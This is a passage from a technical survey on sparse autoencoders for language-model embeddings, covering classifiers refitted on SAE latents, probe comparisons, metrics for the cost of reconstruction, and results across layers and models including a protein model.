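There is probably much less of this at the final layer of a real backbone. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong et al., 2025) describes next-token prediction as multinomial logistic regression on the final representation, with the output layer as its weights. That regression is convex for fixed embeddings, so if pretraining had fully converged and the output layer were used for nothing else, $W_U$ would already be the best linear classifier on $x$ for the pretraining text. Pretraining also adjusts the embeddings so that a linear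 layer can read them, so it would have tended to move the three points in the example until a single threshold separated A from B. Real backbones fall short of this ideal. GPT-2, for example, uses the same matrix for its input and output layers and has no constant for each token. Even so, the latents can only exploit nonlinear structure that pretraining left in the embeddings.

A linear classifier on the latents can beat a linear one on $x$ only when the labels are true next tokens. With soft labels, the target is the backbone's distribution, which is exactly $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U x)$, so a linear classifier on $x$ with $A = W_U$ already has a KL divergence of zero. (In Gemma 2, this requires applying the backbone's logit cap to the classifier's logits too.)

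Liu and colleagues also propose using a supervised linear probe on the embedding as an upper limit on how well an SAE's latents could recover concepts other than the next token. They assume that text comes from discrete hidden concepts, and prove under several conditions that the final representation is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of those concepts given the text. One condition, that the text nearly determines the concepts, is questionable for something like a writer's intent. The three-point example shows that such a limit can fail when the label isn't close to linear in the embedding.

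### The size of the weight matrices

GPT-2 small has 768-dimensional embeddings and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The table assumes an SAE with 24,576 latents, 64 of them active at each position, and leaves out the constants.

| Input and form of the classifier | Weights to fit | Weights used at one position |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding or reconstruction | 38.6 million | 38.6 million |
| Latents | 1.24 billion | 3.2 million |
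| Latents, through a layer of 768 units | 57.5 million | 38.6 million |

The full classifier on the latents has about ten times as many weights as GPT-2 small. At 4 bytes each, the weights take up 4.9 GB, and training with Adam needs about 20 GB because it also stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight. The classifier grows with the vocabulary. Gemma-2-2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a classifier on even 16,384 latents would need 4.2 billion weights.

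Making a prediction takes much less computation than one would expect from these totals, because inactive latents contribute nothing and the classifier only needs the 64 columns of $M$ that belong to active latents. This takes a twelfth of the arithmetic of a classifier on the embedding, though the time spent fetching scattered columns from memory may offset some of the reduction.

The third row is a compromise in which $M$ is a product $AB$, where $B$ turns the latents into 768 numbers and $A$ turns those into logits. If $B$ starts as the decoder and $A$ as the output layer, training in effect gives each latent a new direction, chosen to predict tokens rather than to rebuild the embedding. The logits can still vary in at most 768 independent directions. A wider middle layer would raise this limit, and with 2,048 units the classifier would still have only 153 million weights.

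### Rare tokens and overfitting

Even 100 million training positions are few for a matrix of this size. A latent is active at about 260,000 of them on average, but a token that occurs once in a million positions appears only 100 times. With 64 latents active each time, those 100 appearances involve at most 6,400 different latents. At least 74% of the 24,576 weights in that token's row therefore belong to latents that were never active when the token came next.

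The trouble is that training doesn't leave these weights alone. For the weight that connects latent $i$ to token $v$, the gradient at one position is

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial M_{vi}} = (q_v - y_v)\, c_i$$

where $y_v$ is 1 if token $v$ came next and 0 otherwise. Latents aren't negative. If $v$ never came next while latent $i$ was active, the gradient is therefore positive wherever the latent is active and zero elsewhere, and training keeps lowering the weight. Without regularisation it would go on falling forever. Suppose it has reached −3 when the token finally does follow the latent in new text, with an activation of 2. The token's logit is then 6 lower than it would have been with a weight of zero, which can raise the loss at that position by nearly 6.

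This problem affects a classifier on the embedding less. Such a classifier has only 768 weights per token. The coordinates of $x$ can also be positive or negative, so lowering a weight reduces the token's logit at some positions and raises it at others.

One remedy is to penalise the distance from the backbone's own scores rather than from zero:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_v y_v \ln q_v + \lambda\, \lVert M - W_U W_{\text{dec}} \rVert^2$$

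Where the training text contains little evidence about how a latent relates to a token, the weight then stays near the value that the backbone's output layer implies. Soft labels also help, because $p$ gives even a rare token a small positive target at every position, and the weight stops falling once $q_v$ drops to that target.

The form of the penalty may matter less than its strength. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) used an L1 penalty for classifiers on the latents of an SAE with 512,000 latents and an L2 penalty for classifiers on the raw vectors, and found that changing the penalty type made no difference to performance. Those classifiers predicted a property of a prompt, so they had far fewer weights than a next-token classifier. With a full vocabulary, one should at least report the loss for rare and common tokens separately,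 because the average loss can improve while predictions of rare tokens get worse.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* uses sparsity to bound the gap between a model's loss on a sample and its loss on new text, but the bound doesn't cover a refitted classifier. Its complexity term is $P \ln(em/P)$, where $P$ is the number of latents that are ever active in the dataset and $m$ is the dictionary size. With $P = 10{,}000$ and $m = 24{,}576$, the term is about 19,000, far smaller than the number of weights in a language model. It bounds the logarithm of the number of ways to choose $P$ latents out of $m$, and the proof treats everything else as fixed, including the layers that receive the reconstruction. Refitting the classifier means learning up to 1.24 billion weights from the data, which the term doesn't account for.

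### The same classifier on the original embedding

A classifier refitted on the latents or the reconstruction should be compared with the same kind of classifier refitted on $x$, with the same text, labels and tuning effort. Comparing it with the backbone's normal predictions mixes the effect of changing the input with the effect of refitting, since new weights fitted to, say, legal documents will do better on legal documents whatever their input is.

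Suppose the backbone's loss on some collection of text is 3.30, and a classifier refitted on the latents brings it down to 3.20. That looks like a benefit of the SAE. If a classifier refitted on $x$ reaches 3.10, however, the SAE has cost 0.10, and the apparent benefit came entirely from the refitting. (These numbers are invented.)

A full experiment would measure the loss of five predictors, and the differences between them separate the effects.

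| From | To | What the change in loss measures |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen output layer on $x$ | Refitted classifier on $x$ | Adaptation to the new text |
| Frozen output layer on $\hat{x}$ | Refitted classifier on $\hat{x}$ | The same adaptation, plus correction of the SAE's regular errors |
| Refitted classifier on $x$ | Refitted classifier on $\hat{x}$ | Linearly usable information that the SAE loses |
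| Refitted classifier on $\hat{x}$ | Refitted classifier on $c$ | Gain from giving each latent its own token scores |

If a classifier on the latents $c$ beats the refitted classifier on $x$, a comparison with an ordinary neural network on $x$ is also needed, because the classifier on $c$ is itself a neural network on $x$ whose hidden layer is the SAE's encoder. The ordinary network should have a hidden layer of the same width and learn all its weights from the next-token labels. If it does as well or better, the latents' advantage probably comes from nonlinearity rather than from the particular features the SAE found.

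### Probes on latents at earlier layers

A non-exhaustive literature search found no study that trains a classifier over the full vocabulary on final-layer SAE latents or reconstructions. The closest evidence comes from probes, which use the same kind of classifier to predict a property of a text, usually a yes-or-no one. Most of these results are from middle layers.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran one of the broadest comparisons of classifiers trained on latents and on raw vectors, with 113 tasks such as deciding whether a headline made the front page. They took the vector at the last token of each text from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers and fitted a logistic regression to them. They tried five methods on the raw vectors,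 including logistic regression and small neural networks.

They simulated a researcher who tries every method and keeps the one with the best validation score. With plenty of balanced data, that method was an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, yet including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. They had expected the latents to help more when data were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong, but they found no meaningful improvement in any of these cases.

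SAE probes also tended to generalize less well to new kinds of text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with a score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the score fell to 0.64, because the latent was active on the English phrase but not on the French one. A next-token classifier on the latents could fail in the same way if its training text is much narrower than the text it later processes.

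According to *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers also found in 2025 that SAE probes did worse than probes on the backbone's own vectors when the test data came from a different source than the training data. Training the SAE on masked text narrowed this gap but did not close it. On the eight shifted datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues used, masking raised the average score by 1.48% at layer 8 of Pythia-160M and by 2.4% at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

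Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, report the opposite. Their tasks included detecting toxic messages in several languages and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. They used three layers of each of three Gemma 2 models, the deepest being layer 19 of 26 and layer 31 of 42. In the multilingual task, probes on the latents scored 0.85 to 0.90 and probes on the raw vectors scored 0.80 to 0.85 on F1, a measure that accounts for both false alarms and missed cases. Middle layers usually did slightly better than late ones.

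### Why the probe results disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how much text each probe could use. Gallifant and colleagues summed each latent's activations over all the tokens in a text, then recorded only whether the total was above 1. Their baseline used only the raw vector at the last token. The SAE probe could therefore pick up a toxic word anywhere in the message, while the baseline could use only what the backbone had carried forward to the last token. This is consistent with the proof that latents can't beat the embedding, because the proof assumes that both come from the same positions.

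Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much this matters. With latents from the last token only, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. On a sample of 60 datasets, they then gave the SAE probes each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, while the baselines still used only the last token. The SAE probes won on 19.6%. When they added a baseline that learns which positions of the raw vectors to combine, that share fell to 8.7%.

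An earlier positive result has a similar weakness. In 2024, Bricken and others at Anthropic reported that SAE probes did slightly better than probes on raw vectors. They did give both probes the whole text, using the maximum of each latent for the SAE probe and of each coordinate for the raw-vector probe. But a single coordinate of the residual stream has no particular meaning, so its maximum isn't very informative. Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that this kind of baseline performs poorly. They also point out that the earlier result came from a single dataset, which might be one of the few where SAE probes do better.

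Pooling doesn't fully explain why the results differ. Gallifant and colleagues fitted their probes to the whole dictionary, and suggest that picking a few latents, as Kantamneni and colleagues did, discards part of the signal. Results from both groups give this some support. Kantamneni and colleagues found that their probes improved with more latents and with a higher L0. In the multilingual comparison, the whole dictionary gave the highest scores, although small selections of latents had a better average and varied less when the results included training on one language and testing on another. The choice of tasks may also matter, since Gallifant and colleagues tested far fewer.

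The last-token comparison is the most relevant to next-token prediction, because the classifier receives one vector and predicts one token. The 2.2% is therefore discouraging, although a next-token classifier would use all the active latents rather than 128 chosen in advance. The final-layer embedding also has an advantage that the embeddings in probe studies lack, because pretraining optimised the final layer for predicting the next token but never optimised layer 20 for detecting front-page headlines.

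### Training the SAE and the classifier together

Instead of freezing the SAE, one can let the classifier influence which features it learns. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, do this in a method called ClassifSAE. They start from a backbone that already sorts texts into two to four categories, and train a TopK SAE on one vector per text. In models that write text, this is the vector at the token just before the answer. A small classifier has to reproduce the backbone's answer from a subset of the latents, written $c_{\text{class}}$ here, and its errors are part of the loss:

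$$\text{loss} = \lambda_1\, \text{reconstruction} + \lambda_2\, \mathrm{CE}\big(g(c_{\text{class}}),\, \text{backbone's answer}\big) + \lambda_3\, \text{overuse}$$

CE is the cross-entropy and $g$ is the classifier. The last term penalises latents that are active on more than about a tenth of the texts. The classifier's term encourages the SAE to put whatever determines the answer into the chosen subset of latents, while the other latents help with reconstruction.

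To evaluate the reconstruction, Le Bail and colleagues rebuilt the vector from 20 latents, ran the rest of the backbone on it instead of the small classifier, and counted how often the answer stayed the same. The vector came from the final layer, just before the classification layer, for the first two models in the table, and from the output of the second-to-last block for the other five, which left one more block to run. The table gives the percentage of unchanged answers, averaged over four datasets.

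| Backbone | Ordinary TopK SAE | ClassifSAE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97.4 | 97.7 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| Pythia-1B | 98.1 | 95.9 |
| GPT-J | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 91.3 | 95.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 88.9 | 96.4 |

ClassifSAE helped most in the largest models and was clearly worse only in Pythia-1B. The two versions also differ in the overuse penalty, so the joint classifier may not be the only cause of the improvement. HI-Concept, which uses the backbone's remaining layers during training, preserved at least 98% of answers in every model. But on one of the four datasets, it took roughly four to nine times as long to train as ClassifSAE, depending on the backbone, and its concepts were less coherent.

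These vectors are closer to the output than those in the other probe studies, but the task is very different from next-token prediction. Twenty latents may be enough to separate four categories of news. With only 20 latents, a linear classifier's logits for 50,257 tokens could vary in just 20 directions. A next-token version would need to let the classifier use the whole dictionary, and it would need the large matrix $M$, or a compressed form of it, throughout the SAE's training.

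### Latents as targets in pretraining

Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, use latents for next-token prediction in another way, by training a new language model to predict them. Their method, CoCoMix, takes the latents from a ready-made TopK SAE for GPT-2 small. These are not final-layer latents, because the SAE's reconstruction still passes through later parts of GPT-2 along with the vectors from earlier positions.

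At each position, the method scores how much each latent matters for the actual next token by multiplying the latent's pre-activation by the gradient of GPT-2's loss with respect to that latent. It keeps the latents with the highest scores, and the new model learns to predict them from its own hidden vector. Another layer compresses the model's strongest predictions into one vector, which the method inserts into the sequence after that token's hidden vector. The remaining blocks process both vectors, and an ordinary output layer predicts the next token.

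The table shows results after training on 20 billion tokens of web text. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the cross-entropy, so lower is better. Distillation means training the new model to match GPT-2's next-token probabilities in addition to predicting the text.

| Size of the new model | Ordinary training | Distillation | CoCoMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 25.3 | 25.2 | 24.7 |
| 386 million | 16.3 | 16.4 | 15.9 |
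| 1.38 billion | 14.3 | 14.2 | 13.9 |

Cross-entropy is 0.024 to 0.028 lower than with ordinary training, a small but consistent gain. In a longer run with 200 billion tokens, the largest model matched ordinary training with 21.5% fewer tokens. However, each token takes more computation because the inserted vectors make the sequence longer. Tack and colleagues therefore also compared CoCoMix with a model that inserts a learned but meaningless vector after every token, which takes a similar amount of computation, and CoCoMix still did better.

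The sparse code itself seems to help, since the new model performed worse when it had to predict GPT-2's whole hidden vector instead of selected latents. Tack and colleagues suggest that the full vector includes noise that the SAE leaves out. Choosing latents by their effect on the next token also worked better than choosing the most active ones, which may be useful for fitting a next-token classifier to only part of a dictionary. These ablations used the 69-million-parameter model. They show that latents can be good training targets, but not that they are good classifier inputs, since the new model still predicts from an ordinary dense vector.

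### Models with a built-in concept layer

A concept-bottleneck language model has a layer of concepts just before the output layer, and every prediction has to pass through it. CoCoMix doesn't impose this bottleneck, because the original hidden vectors continue alongside the inserted ones and can carry any information that the predicted latents miss.

The logits of a classifier refitted on final-layer latents are exactly $Mc + a$, so each one splits into contributions from the active latents with no error term, as in a bottleneck model. These contributions explain the classifier, whereas those in a bottleneck model explain the model that people actually use. The backbone still computes its own predictions from $x$, including the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the contributions are informative about the backbone only to the extent that the classifier agrees with it. This is a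 good reason to train the classifier on soft labels and report the KL divergence from the backbone.

The built-in layer requires training or retraining the language model, whereas an SAE and a classifier work with an existing one. The concepts also have to carry all the information the output layer needs, so having too few could make predictions worse. The next-token loss trains the concept layer too, so the network may encode extra information in the exact strengths of its concepts. A concept labelled "past tense" could then take slightly different values for different verbs, and its label would no longer describe everything it encodes.

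## Measuring what the reconstruction costs

A low FVU does not guarantee good predictions, so an SAE meant for next-token prediction needs a separate test of prediction quality. The usual test replaces the embedding with its reconstruction, leaves the rest of the backbone unchanged, and compares the resulting predictions with the original ones on held-out text.

### The replacement test

At the final layer, the test has four steps.

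1. Run the backbone on whole documents that played no part in training the SAE, and save $x$ and the actual next token at every position.
2. Encode and decode each $x$ to get $\hat{x}$, and undo any shift or scaling. If the SAE works on $h^L$, pass its reconstruction through the final normalisation as well.
3. Apply the frozen output layer to $x$ and to $\hat{x}$, including the logit cap if the backbone has one. This gives the original probabilities $p$ and the altered ones $q$.
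4. Compare $p$ and $q$ at every position, then average.

A useful check is to run the same code once with $x$ in place of $\hat{x}$, which should give the backbone's own loss. If it doesn't, the code has probably left out a normalisation or a scaling constant.

At a middle layer, researchers normally replace the vectors at every position at once and then run the remaining blocks.

### Four measures

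Let $L_{\text{orig}}$, $L_{\text{recon}}$ and $L_{\text{zero}}$ be the average next-token cross-entropy with the original embedding, with the reconstruction, and with a vector of zeros. Two of the measures use only these averages:

$$\text{loss increase} = L_{\text{recon}} - L_{\text{orig}}, \qquad \text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{recon}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

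Perplexity rises by a factor of $e$ to the power of the loss increase. The other two measures compare $p$ and $q$ directly. They are the KL divergence from the original distribution, averaged over positions, and top-1 agreement, the share of positions where $p$ and $q$ give the highest probability to the same token.

The table shows four positions in a text with a vocabulary of only two tokens, A and B. Token A comes next each time.

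| Probability of A, original | Probability of A, reconstruction | Change in loss | KL divergence | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.69 | 0.092 | yes |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.69 | 0.105 | yes |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | +0.04 | 0.001 | no |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | +0.55 | 0.409 | yes |

Over the top two rows, the average loss doesn't change, because one prediction improved by as much as the other got worse. Top-1 agreement is also perfect, and only the KL divergence shows that both predictions changed a lot. The bottom two rows show that top-1 agreement doesn't measure the size of a change. A negligible change counts as a disagreement if it swaps two nearly tied tokens, while a large loss of confidence doesn't count if the same token stays on top.

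The KL divergence can also understate damage. Suppose the reconstruction moves 10% of the probability to tokens that have almost no probability under the backbone and scales everything else down evenly. The KL divergence is only $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$, but if 20 tokens are sampled from these predictions, there is an 88% chance that at least one is nonsense. The KL divergence also uses the backbone's predictions as the reference, so it counts a change as damage even where the change improves the prediction of the real text.

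A small loss increase means little on text that the backbone can't predict. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* tested SAEs on English and on random tokens, at layer 6 of GPT-2 small and layer 12 of Gemma-2B, both middle layers. The average absolute difference between the losses with and without the reconstruction was 0.22 bits on English and 0.06 bits on random tokens for GPT-2, and 0.50 and 0.14 bits for Gemma. (One bit is 0.69 nats, the unit that natural logarithms give.) The difference was smaller on random tokens because both models were close to guessing with or without the reconstruction, not because the reconstructions were better.

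### Why loss recovered is usually high

Loss recovered depends heavily on its baseline, and at the final layer we can calculate the baseline loss. If $x$ is zero and the output layer has no bias term, every logit is zero and every token gets the same probability, so the loss is $\ln V$ for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. This is 10.82 for GPT-2 and 11.76 for Llama 3. Zeroing $h^L$ has the same effect in a model with RMSNorm. In a model with LayerNorm, zeroing $h^L$ makes $x$ equal to the vector $\beta$, so the backbone makes the same prediction at every position.

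Even a predictor that knows nothing except how common each token is would do much better than a uniform guess. A reconstruction can therefore recover most of the loss and still predict badly. The two measures convert easily:

$$\text{loss increase} = (1 - \text{loss recovered}) \times (L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}})$$

Zhang and colleagues' ordinary SAE after the last block of Llama-3.1-8B recovered 63% of the loss. If the model's normal loss on their text was about 2.5 nats and their baseline was the zeroed vector, the SAE increased the loss by about 0.37 × 9.26 = 3.4 nats, which multiplies the perplexity by about 30. Their SAE after the last block of GPT-2 small recovered 89%. If the normal loss was 3.3 nats and the baseline was close to a uniform guess, the SAE increased the loss by about 0.8 nats, which more than doubles the perplexity.

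The mean embedding $\bar{x}$, which FVU already uses, is a more sensible baseline. Another baseline keeps each code's values but assigns them to the wrong latents. When *Sparse Semantic Dimension* did this at the same two middle layers, the average difference in loss rose to about 6.5 bits in GPT-2 and 8.5 in Gemma. The loss therefore depends on which latents hold the values, not only on how many latents are active and how large their values are.

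Gao and colleagues also object to the zero baseline. They suggest measuring how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the reconstruction in place. Their SAE with 16 million latents, five sixths of the way through GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to the zero baseline, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction only matched the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

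To make this conversion, we fit a curve of loss against compute for models trained in the same way, find the compute at which the curve reaches $L_{\text{recon}}$, and divide it by the full model's compute. Because these curves are flat, a small increase in loss corresponds to a large reduction in compute. As an invented example, suppose the full model's loss is 0.8 above the lowest achievable value, and this excess is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would have an excess of $0.8 \times 10^{0.05} = 0.90$, so a loss increase of 0.1 would be equivalent to a 90% reduction in compute.

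The compute figure makes the size of a loss increase easier to judge, but it is based on average loss. A large model with an SAE can have the same average loss as a small model without one and still make quite different mistakes. Also, few researchers outside the large laboratories can fit the required curve for the model they study.

### The GPT-2 small SAEs

A widely used set of SAEs shows how the measures work together. Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, trained twelve SAEs, one for each layer label from 0 to 11. Each has about 25,000 latents and was trained with an L1 penalty on 300 million tokens of web text. The table gives half of the results. The original loss is given to only one decimal place, as 3.3.

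| Layer label | Variance explained | L0 | Loss with the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12.2 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 25.8 | 3.48 |
| 6 | 93.90% | 49.7 | 3.44 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 71.1 | 3.45 |
| 10 | 91.12% | 53.8 | 3.52 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59.2 | 3.57 |

The SAE labelled 11 explains 93.3% of the variance with 59 active latents. Using its reconstructions raises the loss from 3.3 to 3.57, which increases the perplexity by 31%. Since the original loss is rounded to one decimal place, the true increase in perplexity could be between about 25% and 38%.

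Bloom doesn't report the loss after zeroing the vector, so this illustration uses the loss of a uniform guess, 10.82, as the baseline. The SAE then recovers an estimated (10.82 − 3.57) / (10.82 − 3.30), or 96%, of the loss. It also explains 93% of the variance, but raises the backbone's perplexity by almost a third.

This SAE is probably not a final-layer one, despite its label. Bloom describes the vectors only as the residual stream, but the L1 term, which grows with the size of the latents, jumps from 4.6 at label 0 to 41.0 at label 1. We would expect this jump if the SAE labelled 0 takes as input the token vectors before any block has added to them. The SAE labelled 11 would then take the vector that enters the last block, and the backbone would still have to run that block on the reconstruction. Anyone using these SAEs should check the hook name stored with the weights, as described for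 TransformerLens above.

The table also shows that variance explained doesn't rank SAEs from different layers correctly. The SAE labelled 11 explains more variance and uses fewer latents than the one labelled 9, but increases the loss by almost twice as much.

### Newer results, layer by layer

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) give the most detailed recent figures in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*. They took existing SAEs for eight layers of Llama-3-8B, which has 32 blocks, kept the 64 largest latents at each position and measured the effect using web text. The table shows six of the eight layers. The model's loss without the SAEs was 5.29 bits.

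| Layer | KL divergence (bits) | Top-1 agreement | Loss with the reconstruction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.05 | 0.8% | 15.72 |
| 12 | 7.70 | 14.7% | 12.13 |
| 20 | 3.87 | 36.2% | 8.73 |
| 24 | 2.96 | 46.6% | 7.90 |
| 28 | 3.06 | 49.6% | 7.84 |
| 30 | 1.11 | 67.0% | 6.21 |

The losses are higher than usual partly because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal averaged every prediction with a uniform guess before computing the loss. After this averaging, even a correct prediction made with complete certainty has a loss of about 1 bit.

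Reconstruction is by far the best at layer 30, which is near the end of the model but is not the final layer, and even there it changes the top token at a third of all positions. One measure isn't enough to compare layers, because layer 24 has a lower KL divergence than layer 28 but worse top-1 agreement and loss.

Individual predictions also vary widely around these averages. One prompt states that no musician is completely silent on stage and that Mira, a violinist, is a musician. The backbone completes it with "silent", and the KL divergence with the layer-24 reconstruction was 0.01 bits. On a similar prompt about an enzyme, the divergence was 1.47 bits, and the top token changed from the beginning of "insoluble" to "a".

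Later layers are not always better. In GPT-2 small, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found much less difference between layers, and in Bloom's results the loss is highest at the end. The test also limited the Llama SAEs to 64 latents, which may have hurt their results, since they may not have been trained with that limit. If some layers' SAEs depended on more latents than others, the limit would account for part of the trend.

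There are few results for the last block, and most are discouraging. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) trained TopK SAEs on four language models. At the last block of Pythia-70M, before the final normalisation, even the ordinary SAE had a negative loss recovered, meaning that replacing the activations with its reconstructions gave worse next-token predictions than replacing them with zeros. Mendoza-Smith left this layer out of the main comparison and attributes the failure to the stage of the model rather than to the type of SAE.

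The final normalisation may explain how a reconstruction can do worse than a uniform guess. It rescales every vector to about the same length, so even a poor reconstruction produces confident logits, and a confident wrong prediction can have a much higher loss than a uniform one. The training set was also small for SAE research. The paper's main experiments used 200,000 vectors, whereas Gao and colleagues needed billions of tokens to train their SAEs to convergence.

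Delisle and Tan's SAE for the last block of Pythia-1.4B did less badly, but its loss was still higher than at the middle block. All these last-block results are for $h^L$, so we can't infer from them how an SAE trained on $x$ would do.

### A last-layer test on proteins

The last-layer test with the best outcome used a protein model. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) trained SAEs on layers 18 and 36 of ESM2-3B, which predicts hidden amino acids in a protein sequence. Layer 36 is the model's last layer. A second model, ESMFold, uses ESM2-3B's vectors to predict the protein's three-dimensional shape.

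They measured the loss only at layer 18. With fewer than 10 active latents, the cross-entropy rose by about 2.5 to 3.0. That is a very large increase, because guessing uniformly among the 20 standard amino acids gives a loss of 3.0. With more than 100 active latents, the increase was close to zero for TopK and for a variant that nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

At layer 36, they measured the effect on the predicted protein shape instead. ESMFold normally receives vectors from all layers, so they removed the others and supplied only layer 36's vectors, either original or reconstructed. The error is the typical distance in ångströms between corresponding atoms in two structures, reported with its standard deviation over 17 proteins.

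| Comparison | Distance (Å) |
|---|---|
| Experiment and ESMFold with all layers | 3.1 ± 2.5 |
| Experiment and ESMFold with no layers | 15.1 ± 5.9 |
| Experiment and ESMFold with layer 36 only | 2.9 ± 2.1 |
| Experiment and ESMFold with the reconstruction of layer 36 | 3.2 ± 2.6 |
| ESMFold with layer 36 and ESMFold with its reconstruction | 3.1 ± 4.4 |

The reconstruction raised the average error by only 0.3 Å. In a separate sweep, 8 to 32 active latents were enough for reasonable accuracy. Parsan and colleagues conclude that the SAE preserves the structural information.

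In the last row, the structures predicted from the reconstruction differ from the original predictions by 3.1 Å on average, about as much as either set differs from experiment. The large standard deviation means that some proteins changed much more than others. This suggests that the SAE preserved the average accuracy better than the individual predictions. Similarly, average loss can stay the same even when individual losses change, because the changes can cancel.

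The set of proteins was also favourable, because Parsan and colleagues started with 34 and removed long sequences and those on which ESMFold itself had an error above 10 Å. The result shows that a last-layer SAE can preserve the information a later model uses, but it provides little evidence about next-token prediction, where the output layer must distinguish among tens of thousands of tokens.

### High variance explained, poor prediction

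The clearest mismatch between the two kinds of measure comes from a researcher's log published online, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*. Its TopK SAEs have 8 active latents and were each trained on 10 million tokens, using the outputs of a middle block (layer 3 in Pythia-70M or layer 12 in Pythia-410M).

| | Pythia-70M, layer 3 | Pythia-410M, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 80.7% | 96.1% |
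| Error as a share of the vector's length | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Rise in loss, relative to the original loss | 66% | 76.5% |

The SAE for the larger model explains nearly all the variance, but using its reconstructions raised the model's loss by more than three quarters. The larger model's vectors have about 18 times as much variance as the smaller model's, nearly all of it along one direction, which inflates the variance explained, as described earlier for massive activations. The error relative to the vector's length is not divided by this variance, and it correctly shows that the larger model's reconstruction is worse.

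The comparison between the two models is less certain than the mismatch. The confidence intervals for the loss overlap, there was only one training run per setting, and 10 million tokens is very little training data for an SAE. When the same researcher trained the Pythia-70M SAE on 50 million tokens, the increase in loss fell from 66% to 33%, while variance explained rose only from 80.7% to 86.3%. With 32 active latents and 100 million tokens, loss increased by 10.2% in Pythia-70M and 8.0% in Pythia-410M, so the larger model no longer did worse.

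Scores with similar names can be calculated differently. The log's "patched loss score", for example, is $2 - L_{\text{recon}}/L_{\text{orig}}$, which doesn't involve a zeroed vector. For the GPT-2 SAE labelled 11, it gives 92%, compared with 96% for the illustrative loss recovered above.

An SAE can also recover most of the loss despite a large reconstruction error. Mendoza-Smith's SAE for layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B, a middle layer, had an average error of 49% of the vector's length and recovered 98.3% of the loss. At layer 3 of Pythia-70M, the error was only 34%, but the SAE recovered less, 94.7%. A more compact SAE for the same Qwen layer had an error of 68% and still recovered 91.9%. This is partly because the baseline is lenient and partly because errors in some directions harm the prediction more than errors in others.

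### The gap in a formal guarantee

The difference in loss between the backbone and the substitute also appears in mathematical guarantees about new text. Let $R$ be a model's risk, meaning its average loss over all the text it might encounter. On any one text, the backbone's loss is at most the substitute's loss plus the absolute difference between the two. Averaging over all texts gives

$$R_{\text{backbone}} \;\le\; R_{\text{substitute}} + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = \text{average of } \lvert \ell_{\text{backbone}} - \ell_{\text{substitute}} \rvert$$

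where $\ell$ is the average loss over one sequence. Taking the absolute value prevents gains on some sequences from cancelling losses on others, though changes within a sequence can still cancel.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension* turns this inequality into a bound that one can compute from a sample of $N$ sequences. It holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

$$R_{\text{backbone}} \le \hat{R} + \hat{\epsilon} + B\,\big[\eta + s(C, 2) + s(0, 4)\big], \qquad s(a, k) = \sqrt{\frac{a + \ln(k/\delta)}{2N}}$$

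Here $\hat{R}$ and $\hat{\epsilon}$ are the substitute's loss and the gap on the sample, and $B$ is the highest possible loss. The bound restricts the substitute to a pool of $P$ latents out of $m$, and $\eta$ is the probability that a new text requires a latent from outside the pool. The two $s$ terms allow for the chance that the sample was unusually easy. The first also includes $C = P \ln(em/P)$, which accounts for the freedom to choose the pool.

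The guarantee requires that the backbone and the SAE be fixed before anyone draws the sample, and that the sequences, here 32 tokens each, be independent draws from the same distribution as future text. The loss must also have an upper limit, which is why both papers mix predictions with a uniform distribution, and a pool with a small $\eta$ must exist.

With 70,000 sequences and 64 active latents, the parts of the bound were as follows, in bits. Both SAEs are for middle layers.

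| | GPT-2 small, layer 6 | Gemma-2B, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the substitute | 7.35 | 6.39 |
| Gap | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Latents outside the pool | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Choice of the pool | 6.96 | 6.49 |
| Total, including sampling error in the gap | 14.86 | 13.60 |
| Uniform guess | 15.62 | 17.97 |

Both totals are below the loss of a uniform guess, so the guarantee is informative, but it is very loose, and the paper acknowledges a tighter one. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample's average is likely to be from the true average. Applied directly to the backbone's measured loss, it would add less than 0.1 bits with this many sequences.

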